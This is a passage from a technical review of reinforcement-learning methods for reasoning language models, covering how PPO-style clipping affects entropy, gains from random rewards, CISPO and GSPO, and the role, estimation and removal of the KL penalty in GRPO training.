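The evidence consists of two training curves. With clip-higher, entropy stayed higher and accuracy on AIME rose by two points. The tokens that hit the upper limit also had an average probability below 0.2. This fits the argument, but the average would be lowered in any case, because a token with a probability above 0.83 cannot increase by the 20% needed to reach the limit. Neither the curves nor the average shows whether the additional variety came from tokens that matter for reasoning or from rare tokens in general.

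### How each limit changes entropy

Random rewards make it possible to study clipping separately from learning. If a coin flip decides each reward, advantages have nothing to do with the responses, and without clipping the upward and downward pushes on any token cancel on average. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, work out what remains with clipping:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta u]=\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le1+\varepsilon\\[2pt] -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

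Here $\mu$ is the average advantage with negative values counted as zero, which is about 0.48 for 16 responses that each have an even chance of being rewarded. When a token's probability ratio is above the upper limit, clipping removes the updates that would raise it and keeps those that would lower it, so the ratio tends to fall. Below the lower limit, only the updates that would raise the ratio remain, so it tends to rise again.

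Most tokens that cross either limit are unlikely ones. A token with probability 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, and its logit would have to drop by 1.25 to cross the lower one, compared with 0.22 for a token with probability 0.01. The upper limit therefore reduces entropy by pushing down unlikely tokens that had gained probability, while the lower limit increases entropy by pushing up unlikely tokens that had lost it.

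Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a formula. For a simplified update rule and random rewards, the change in entropy at one position is approximately proportional to

$$q_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}}-H)-q_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}}-H)$$

Here $q_{\text{low}}$ is the probability that the policy picks a token whose ratio is below the lower limit, and $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over such tokens, a measure of how surprising they are. The other two symbols are defined the same way for the upper limit. Since $H$ is the average surprise over all tokens, the signs of the two effects depend on whether the tokens beyond the limits are more surprising than average.

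The effect of clipping on entropy depends on the distribution. When Park and colleagues trained a randomly initialised model, whose next-token probabilities are nearly equal, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy. Their proof assumes that one token has almost all the probability. With ordinary gradient steps, clipping limits of 0.2 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that token needs a probability of about 98.7%. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 63% of positions had a token with a probability of at least 99% before training, and 86% did after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, but those positions are predictable and contribute little entropy. For the others, the evidence has to come from experiments.

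In the cleanest experiment, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with real rewards for one step, copied the model and optimiser state, and took the second step with neither clipping limit, one of them, or both. Adding the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005, and adding the upper limit reduced it by 0.0016. Both effects kept their signs when the other limit was also active. Longer runs with random rewards gave consistent results. With both limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the larger effect and entropy fell.

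Real rewards reduce entropy on their own, because training suppresses wrong lines of reasoning. With no upper clipping limit and a lower limit of 0.2, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real ones. Clipping is therefore one cause of entropy collapse, and loosening the upper limit can slow the collapse but may not prevent it.

To test whether the additional variety is useful, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting. They report the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) and its average accuracy over those attempts. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation across runs.

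| Limits | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit raised the share of problems the model solved at least once by five percentage points but hardly changed its average accuracy. A sweep over 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model showed the same pattern, with entropy correlating strongly with pass@32 but not clearly with average accuracy. Varied answers are therefore more useful to someone who samples many and can check them than to someone who uses a single answer.

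Removing a limit also made results vary more between runs, which these averages do not show. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard deviation of average accuracy across runs was 2 points with both limits active, 11 without the upper limit and 12.5 without the lower one. With three runs per setting, one very bad run could explain each of the larger figures. PPO introduced clipping to keep training stable, and DAPO's modest increase of the upper limit to 0.28 gives up less stability than removing the limit would.

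The results support DAPO's decision to loosen only the upper limit, since loosening the lower one would reduce entropy. They also suggest an option DAPO did not test, tightening the lower limit.

### Accuracy gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards can also raise accuracy. They trained ten models on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems, using GRPO without a KL term, and replaced the usual reward with increasingly uninformative ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

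| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | A majority-vote answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Most rewarded responses happening to be right does not explain the effect of the random reward. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so responses with below-average rewards are penalised. When rewards are random and most of the rewarded responses are right, most of the penalised ones are too, and the two cancel.

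The probability of a reward also made little difference in the end, unless it was zero. Accuracy eventually rose even with a reward for one response in a thousand, when only about one of the 64 prompts in a rollout has a group with mixed rewards. With a probability of zero, accuracy did not change because every advantage is zero.

These gains depended on the model and the test. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more slowly, and Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models gained little or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, ground-truth rewards clearly outperformed the weak and spurious rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This pattern fits data contamination, since Qwen models may have seen the older test problems during pretraining.

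Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain from random rewards to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before any reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses containing code to 95.6%. Making the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training, which is 70% of the gain from random rewards. The same opening made Llama models perform much worse.

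A random reward can strengthen this habit consistently only if something favours what the model already does, and Shao and colleagues propose that clipping does this. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach the upper limit, because it is above 1, so clipping only biases the token upward, and only if its probability falls far enough. A token at 0.02 is biased downward as soon as its probability passes 0.024. Probability therefore drifts towards tokens that were already likely, which for Qwen2.5-Math often lead to code.

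They tested the explanation by removing clipping in three ways. The first run turned it off in the loss. The second used mini-batches as large as the rollout, and the third used smaller rollouts, so both took a single update per rollout and every ratio stayed at one. With clipping, accuracy rose by about 21 points, and none of the three runs without it reproduced that gain in 650 steps. The first run is the most informative because it changes only the clipping, while the other two also change the batch size or the amount of data per rollout.

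The first version of the paper by Shao and colleagues, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision gives clipping bias as the explanation. However, an appendix reports that runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

### Replies to the clipping explanation

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same main settings and got a different result. Across several runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

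They also argue that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a learning signal. By their calculation, the ordinary part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is weaker than the experiment because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, only the correction has a nonzero average. If the ordinary part is independent from one update to the next, its sum grows only with the square root of the number of updates. The sum of a constant correction one seventeenth as large would match it after about $17^2\approx 290$ updates, fewer than a training run makes. Since 17 is a lower bound, it could take longer. The factor of 17 is also approximate, because the calculation inserts the optimiser's learning rate into a simplified update rule.

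A stronger objection is that falling entropy alone can't explain the gains, because accuracy can rise whether entropy falls or rises. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell with clipping, as Park and colleagues also found, and rose without it, and some runs of both kinds became more accurate.

Chen and colleagues show that noise itself can change entropy, which could explain why entropy rises without clipping even though random pushes cancel on average. A policy with two options has the highest entropy when both are equally likely, so random steps away from that point reduce it. If one option already has more than about 82% of the probability, the entropy curve flattens out towards zero, so a random step towards the less likely option raises entropy more than an equal step the other way lowers it. This noise affects the variety of answers but doesn't favour right ones.

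Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help strong models because those models lose less of the correct signal. Consider a group of $G$ responses, of which $n$ are right. With correct rewards of 1 and 0, the right answers together score $n(G-n)/G$ above the group mean. Chen and colleagues calculate that random rewards reduce this total, on average, by

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

The reduction shrinks as a strong model gets more answers right, but it always equals the whole signal, so on average no signal remains for strong or weak models. With 12 right answers out of 16, correct rewards give a total of 3 and random rewards remove 3. The standard deviation of the total falls from 1.0 with eight right answers to 0.48 with 15. The theoretical model therefore explains why accuracy fluctuates less for strong models, but not why it should rise.

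In Chen and colleagues' experiments, random rewards also improved DeepSeek's distilled R1 model based on Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the gains aren't limited to Qwen models. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150. DeepSeek had reported 89.1% for the same model before any further training, so some of the gain may come from finishing within a length limit or presenting the answer correctly. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on harder AIME problems brought no meaningful improvement.

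Other researchers doubt that the gains are consistent. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) attribute the reported gains to algorithmic heuristics and evaluation artefacts, and found that random rewards can make reasoning worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations. It describes the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

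The conflicting results are compatible if random-reward training is mostly a random walk and clipping adds a small drift towards the model's existing behaviour. Some unclipped runs would then improve by luck, and some clipped runs would get worse. Testing this would take enough clipped and unclipped runs with the same prompt to distinguish a difference in average accuracy from variation between seeds. Until then, the random-reward gains are better evidence about Qwen2.5-Math and its benchmarks than about clipping. They also show that a gain on these models needs a control, and *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with an uninformative reward.

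### CISPO and GSPO

DAPO keeps PPO's rule and changes one limit. Two other methods from 2025 change what the limits apply to.

The Chinese company MiniMax introduced CISPO in its report on the MiniMax-M1 model. The method limits the weight of a token's gradient but never removes the gradient. Each token contributes

$$\text{sg}\left[\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\right]\hat A_{i,t}\,\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

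where sg means that the trainer treats the bracket as a constant when it computes the gradient. Suppose a token in a right answer has a ratio of 1.5 and the upper limit is 0.28. Under DAPO its gradient is zero. Under CISPO it keeps a gradient with a weight of 1.28.

MiniMax's reasoning resembles DAPO's. Words such as "However" and "Wait" are rare but can start a useful reconsideration, and ordinary clipping stopped reinforcing them after the first update. In MiniMax's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 with half as many training steps. The drawback is that CISPO, unlike PPO, keeps pushing a token's probability however far it has already moved.

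GSPO, the method with one ratio per response, instead clips whole responses. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team, reports better efficiency and accuracy than GRPO. It also reports more stable training of mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the network's parameters. In these models, a small update can send a token through different parameters and change its ratio abruptly. Averaging over the whole response dampens these jumps.

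The averaging also lets unlikely tokens rise further. Suppose a correct response has 1,000 tokens and the upper limit is 1.0025, as in Meituan's GSPO experiments. If two tokens have tripled in probability and the rest are unchanged, the response's ratio is 1.0022, so every token keeps its gradient. GRPO would have clipped the two that tripled. If a third token triples, the ratio rises to 1.0033 and the entire response is clipped, so none of its tokens contribute to the update.

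In the Qwen team's comparison, GSPO clipped about 15% of tokens and GRPO about 0.13%, yet the model trained with GSPO improved more for the same amount of computation, so a low clipping rate doesn't show that a clipping rule works well. The team also describes GRPO as prone to irreversible collapse in long runs. The companies that developed CISPO and GSPO ran the comparisons for their own methods.

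## The KL term and what changes when it is dropped

The KL term compares the policy with a reference model, usually the model that training started from, whereas clipping compares it with the version that sampled the current batch. The term comes from training on human preferences, where it has a clear purpose. Reasoning models get their rewards from rules, and researchers disagree about whether the term still helps there. GRPO's usual way of computing the term also penalises a different quantity from the one in the formula.

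### Why preference training needs the penalty

In preference training, people compare responses, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model learns from the reference model's responses, so it is accurate only for similar ones. A policy that moves far away may find responses that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. The KL term discourages such moves:

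$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[R(q,o)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(o\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)}\right]$$

The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(o\mid q)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)\,e^{R(q,o)/\beta}}{Z(q)}$$

where $Z(q)$ scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for $R$ and insert the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(q)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

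The KL penalty therefore makes the optimal policy $\pi^*$ unique. Among equally rewarded responses, $\pi^*$ keeps the reference model's relative frequencies. If the reference model writes one correct proof three times as often as another, $\pi^*$ does too. Without the penalty, any policy that always earns the top reward is optimal, including one that gives the same solution in the same words every time.

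The KL term also limits how far the optimum can be from the reference model. Since $\pi^*$ scores at least as well on the objective as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can't exceed its gain in reward divided by $\beta$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most 25 with *DeepSeekMath*'s $\beta$ of 0.04 and 1,000 with *DeepSeek-R1*'s 0.001.

These limits are loose. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time. A policy that always solves it, but keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged, has a divergence of only $\ln 100\approx4.6$, which gives a penalty of 0.0046 at $\beta=0.001$. A real policy drifts further than necessary, though, and the divergence adds up over tokens. At an average of 0.05 per token, the divergence over an 8,000-token response is 400, and the penalty at the same $\beta$ is 0.4.

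All of this describes the optimum, which a training run may never reach. It also applies only to the training prompts. A penalty on mathematics problems does not directly limit how the model responds to other prompts, such as a request it should refuse.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the trade-off, because it enlarges the reward part of the gradient but not the KL part. The penalty's weight relative to the reward is $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The penalty therefore counts about half as much for a group with one right answer out of 16 as for an evenly split group.

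### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

Training code can't sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy sampled. The three common estimators come from a blog post by John Schulman. With $r=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token, they are

$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\log r$$

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that OpenAI used $k_1$ for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, and that *DeepSeekMath* uses $k_3$.

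Suppose only two tokens are possible. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy now gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

| Sampled token | Policy | Reference | $r$ | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |

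The true divergence is 0.193, so $k_1$ and $k_3$ are right on average and $k_2$ is slightly too low. Many implementers prefer $k_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

### Which divergence the loss minimises

GRPO adds $k_3$ to the loss, and the software differentiates it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this does not produce the gradient of the divergence in the formula. A change in the policy affects both the estimate for each token and how often the policy samples that token. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

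$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$$

Differentiating the loss gives only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]$, because the sampling took place before the software computed the loss. For $k_3$, the gradient at one token is $(1-r)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. When the samples come from the current policy, its average is

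$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[(1-r)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right]=0-\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The zero appears because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the policy, which is also why subtracting a baseline adds no bias. In the remaining average, the policy's probability cancels against the denominator of $r$, so GRPO's KL term minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ instead of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Tang and Munos call the first of these "reverse KL", while other authors use that name for the second.

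Both divergences are zero when the models agree, but they penalize different kinds of deviation. The correct gradient weights a sampled token's $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by $-\log r$, while GRPO's gradient uses $1-r$.

| What training has done to the token | $r$ | Correct weight | GRPO's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised its probability from 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.002 | 6.2 | 0.998 |
| Lowered its probability from 0.5 to 0.001 | 500 | −6.2 | −499 |

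When the policy starts to favor a new token, GRPO's KL penalty discourages it only weakly, because the penalty's weight in that case never exceeds 1. The penalty is much stronger on the rare occasions when the policy samples a token whose probability it has reduced to nearly zero.

The optimum changes too. If a response were a single choice, Tang and Munos show, the swapped penalty would lead to

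$$\pi^*_{\text{swap}}(o)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{\lambda-R(o)}$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the probabilities sum to one. The table applies both formulas to a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no division by the standard deviation.

| $\beta$ | Success rate with $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Success rate with $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ |
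|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 96.0% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

When $\beta$ is small, wrong answers keep a total probability of roughly $\beta$ under the swapped penalty, but almost none under the intended one. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies under both penalties.

An early token in a response influences which later tokens the policy can sample, and a loss that treats each position separately leaves out this effect. Tang and Munos conclude that GRPO's gradient matches the swapped divergence at each position but is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

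### Putting the penalty in the reward

Preference training with PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty $k$ from the reward and treats it as a constant when differentiating. The policy gradient then includes $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$ but omits $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]$. For $k_1$, this gives the exact KL gradient because the omitted term is zero.

The next table gives the average gradient with respect to A's logit in the two-token example. The correct value is 0.222. Training moves against this gradient, so a positive value means the policy moves back towards the reference model.

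| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.222 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| $k_3$ | −0.078 | 0.300 |

Moving the KL estimator $k_1$ from the reward into the loss removes the penalty and leaves only noise in the gradient. Moving $k_3$ from the loss into the reward is worse, because it drives the policy away from the reference model. $k_2$ gives the correct gradient when used in the loss, even though its estimate of the KL divergence is biased.

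Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the KL estimators $k_1$ and $k_3$ in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$. With $k_1$ in the loss, some of the Qwen runs and most of the Llama runs were unstable. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss, which GRPO uses.

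Of these two, $k_1$ in the reward gave more accurate models. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen's accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. But the penalty's strength can differ at the same $\beta$, as the 0.222 and 0.300 in the table show. Lower values of $\beta$ also gave better results with both methods, so part of the gain could come from a weaker penalty rather than a correct gradient.

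Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing the reward each method reached at the same divergence from the reference model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH and found almost no difference between the correct gradient and GRPO's, probably because the policy stayed close to its reference. When they trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model, GRPO's estimator made little progress but the correct gradient worked. In this case, the two models start far apart. They suspect the error could also matter in long reasoning runs, where the policy has time to drift from its reference, but did not test this.

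When the penalty is moved into the reward in standard GRPO and every answer in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation inflates small differences in the penalty, as it does with DAPO's length penalty. Shah and colleagues did not face this problem because they used only RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which don't divide by the standard deviation. Their recommendation to put $k_1$ in the reward therefore needs further testing in standard GRPO.

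### DeepSeek's correction

DeepSeek changed its estimator in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a later model. The new version multiplies $k_3$ by the probability ratio between the current policy and the one that sampled the token:

$$\rho\,k_3=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

The ratio corrects for samples that come from an older policy. It also restores the missing part of the gradient, because it depends on $\theta$ itself:

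$$\nabla_\theta(\rho\,k_3)=\rho\,(k_3+1-r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\rho\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

This is the correct weight from the earlier table, multiplied by the ratio. For the token whose probability fell from 0.5 to 0.001, the weight at the first update is −6.2 instead of −499. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, huge weights like −499 cause noisy updates that gradually degrade the samples and destabilise training.

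The gradient must flow through the ratio $\rho$. If the code treats $\rho$ as a constant, the first update after sampling uses the old, swapped gradient, even though the loss value is the same. The correction is also applied position by position, so it still ignores how early tokens affect later ones.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* includes no experiment that isolates the change, but it reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

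### The case for dropping the term

Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based reward removes the original reason for the KL penalty, because a rule that compares final answers stays equally accurate however far the policy moves from the reference model. This argument holds only to the extent that the rule measures what the team wants, since a policy can also exploit a loosely written rule.

Dropping the term also saves memory and computation. For a model with 32 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the reference copy takes 64 GB, and the trainer has to run every response through it.

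*DAPO* adds that a policy has to move far from the base model to learn long reasoning, so there is no point in keeping it close. But neither *DAPO* nor the Dr. GRPO paper measures the effect of dropping the KL term. *DAPO*'s ablation has no row for it, and Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero throughout, citing another team's results to suggest that this may improve accuracy.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models using PPO with no KL penalty in either the reward or the loss. Training was stable, and the 32B model scored higher on three benchmarks than DeepSeek's R1-Zero version of the same base model, with a tenth of the training steps. A large run can therefore succeed without the penalty, but this comparison can't show that dropping it caused the improvement, because the algorithm and the data also differed.

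*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, reports that the KL term considerably restricted growth in response length in the team's ablation. That would make sense for a penalty in the reward, since each additional token can increase the total penalty. The survey also lists two replications, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the KL loss and still improved substantially.

The most direct evidence against the KL term comes from *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). The Skywork team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with $\beta=0.001$, then continued from that checkpoint in two runs, one with the same $\beta$ and one with $\beta=0$. In the run with the penalty, the policy moved back towards the reference model until the divergence was close to zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 no longer improved much.

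Oddly, the KL penalty allowed the policy to move away from the reference model in the first stage but pulled it back in the second. Perhaps more groups had only correct answers by then, so their advantages were zero and the KL term was the only source of gradient on those prompts. Even with a $\beta$ of 0.001, the penalty can add up to a sizeable amount over a long response.

### The case for keeping it

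Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, reached the opposite conclusion with a much smaller penalty. They used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL, which takes images and video as input, on questions about distances, sizes and directions in filmed rooms. Training easily collapsed without the KL term, and a $\beta$ of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.

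The published evidence is a single plot of the format reward, which a response earns for putting its reasoning and answer in the required tags. It includes no benchmark score for $\beta=0$. Liao and colleagues trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They suggest the collapse may be specific to this kind of problem.

A penalty this small could still affect training because of how the optimiser scales gradients. When most groups have zero reward variance, a few noisy groups determine the update, and an optimiser such as AdamW scales small gradients up. A weak but steady pull towards the reference model might then be enough to counter the noise. An experiment that varied the learning rate and the number of groups with non-zero reward variance could test this explanation.

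NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also keeps a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.0001, in a run of about 16,000 GPU hours on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In an ablation, entropy fell sharply under plain GRPO without the KL term and fell less with it. DAPO's clip-higher also slowed the fall, and the final recipe uses both clip-higher and the KL term.

GRPO's swapped divergence may be an advantage here, since it responds most strongly when the policy stops using tokens that the reference model still uses. But the ablation doesn't compare clip-higher alone with clip-higher plus the penalty, so it doesn't show whether the final recipe needed the KL term. Higher entropy also doesn't prove better learning, because a tighter lower clip limit in the same report raised entropy without improving the results.

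The NVIDIA team thinks the arguments for dropping the KL term apply mainly to base models. A distilled reasoning model already writes coherent long solutions, so its starting point is worth preserving. The Skywork team also started from a distilled R1 model but found the penalty harmful, which complicates this explanation. However, Skywork's $\beta$ was ten times as large, and the team kept the original model as the reference in its second stage.

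The penalty also seems to help when the samples are old. In asynchronous training, one set of processors keeps generating responses while another updates the policy, so the responses come from a policy several updates behind. Shah and colleagues used Dr. GRPO with $\beta=0.005$ to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the Countdown puzzle at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, which is roughly how many updates the sampling lags behind. Training was unstable without a penalty, and either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilised it. A run with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH gave the same result. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* trained stably without a penalty, but it updated its policy only once per batch of fresh samples.

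The timing of dropping the KL term may also matter. *KairosVL* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about time series, reports better results from keeping the term in the first of two training rounds and dropping it in the second than from keeping it in both or neither. This suggests that the term may help stability early on and hinder training later, though it is only one comparison on an unusual task.

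### Resetting the reference model

A team can also keep the penalty but replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. This reset drops the divergence to zero, so the policy can move further. *DeepSeek-R1* reset the reference every 400 steps. The NVIDIA team reset it when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and restarted the optimiser at the same time.

The formula for the optimum shows what resets do to the penalty over a whole run. If each phase reached its optimum before the next reset, every phase would multiply the probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$ once more. After $n$ phases, the result would be

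$$\pi_n(o\mid q)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid q)\,e^{nR(q,o)/\beta}$$

which is the optimum for a fixed reference and a penalty of $\beta/n$. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps contain 26 phases, so its $\beta$ of 0.001 would amount to about 0.00004 relative to the starting model. Real phases stop short of their optimum, and GRPO's gradient follows the swapped divergence, so this is only a rough guide. It does show that resets gradually weaken the tie to the starting model while keeping each phase close to its own reference.

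NVIDIA's clearest evidence for resetting the reference model comes from the first of its eight training runs. When the team continued that run without a reset, scores on Codeforces, a set of programming problems, dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, validation scores kept improving. But the reset also restarted the optimiser, so the optimiser's accumulated state could have caused the drop instead of the old reference model. Several later resets coincided with new training data, a penalty for responses that failed to stop, or more responses per prompt, so they are even weaker evidence about the reference model's effect.

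For asynchronous training, Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between runs with and without a KL penalty. This would keep the reference close enough to stabilize training while still letting the policy move far from its starting point over a long run.

### What still limits drift when β is zero

Without a KL term, PPO's clipping still restrains how far the policy moves from the one that generated the current rollout. But this reference point resets with each rollout, so small changes can add up to any distance. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* lists a clip limit of 0.2, but the limit had no effect because training took only one policy step per rollout.

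Without the KL term, the learning rate and the number of steps still limited how far the parameters could move. AdamW changes each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. Hu and colleagues used a rate of one millionth, so the first 1,100 steps of their 32B run could have moved each parameter by at most about 0.0011. Such small shifts can still change a model's behaviour considerably when billions of parameters move together.

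Zero-variance groups also limit drift on problems the policy has mastered, although updates from other problems still affect its answers to them.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* drops the whole of response $i$ from the reward part of the loss if its advantage is negative and the average of $-\log\rho_{i,t}$ over its tokens exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is again the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$.

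Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1 and every token in a wrong answer has become 10% less likely since sampling. The average log ratio between the old and new probabilities is then 0.105, which exceeds $\delta$, so the response is dropped from the loss. DeepSeek takes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ directly from the sampling software, so the test also catches wrong answers to which the sampling and training programs assign different probabilities. Right answers stay in the loss however large the difference is.

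These mechanisms all limit how fast the policy moves, but none keeps it close to the starting model. A team that sets $\beta$ to zero can still measure how far the policy has moved by loading the original model at occasional checkpoints and computing the KL divergence on a fixed set of prompts. Including prompts unrelated to the training task would reveal drift that even a KL penalty on the training prompts could miss.

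## What training software runs under the name GRPO

Most teams use a library instead of writing their own GRPO code, and the library's defaults apply to any setting they don't specify. These defaults differ between libraries and change between versions, so two runs described as GRPO can optimise different objectives. Many libraries also sample responses with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which makes training off-policy even when every response is sampled from the current model.

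### A division by length in five PPO codebases

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues compared PPO's formula with the code of five open-source implementations: the general training libraries TRL (from Hugging Face), OpenRLHF and verl, and the replications SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided each response's loss by its length, although the formula only sums over tokens. PPO users were already running code of this kind before DeepSeek published GRPO, whose formula includes the division explicitly.

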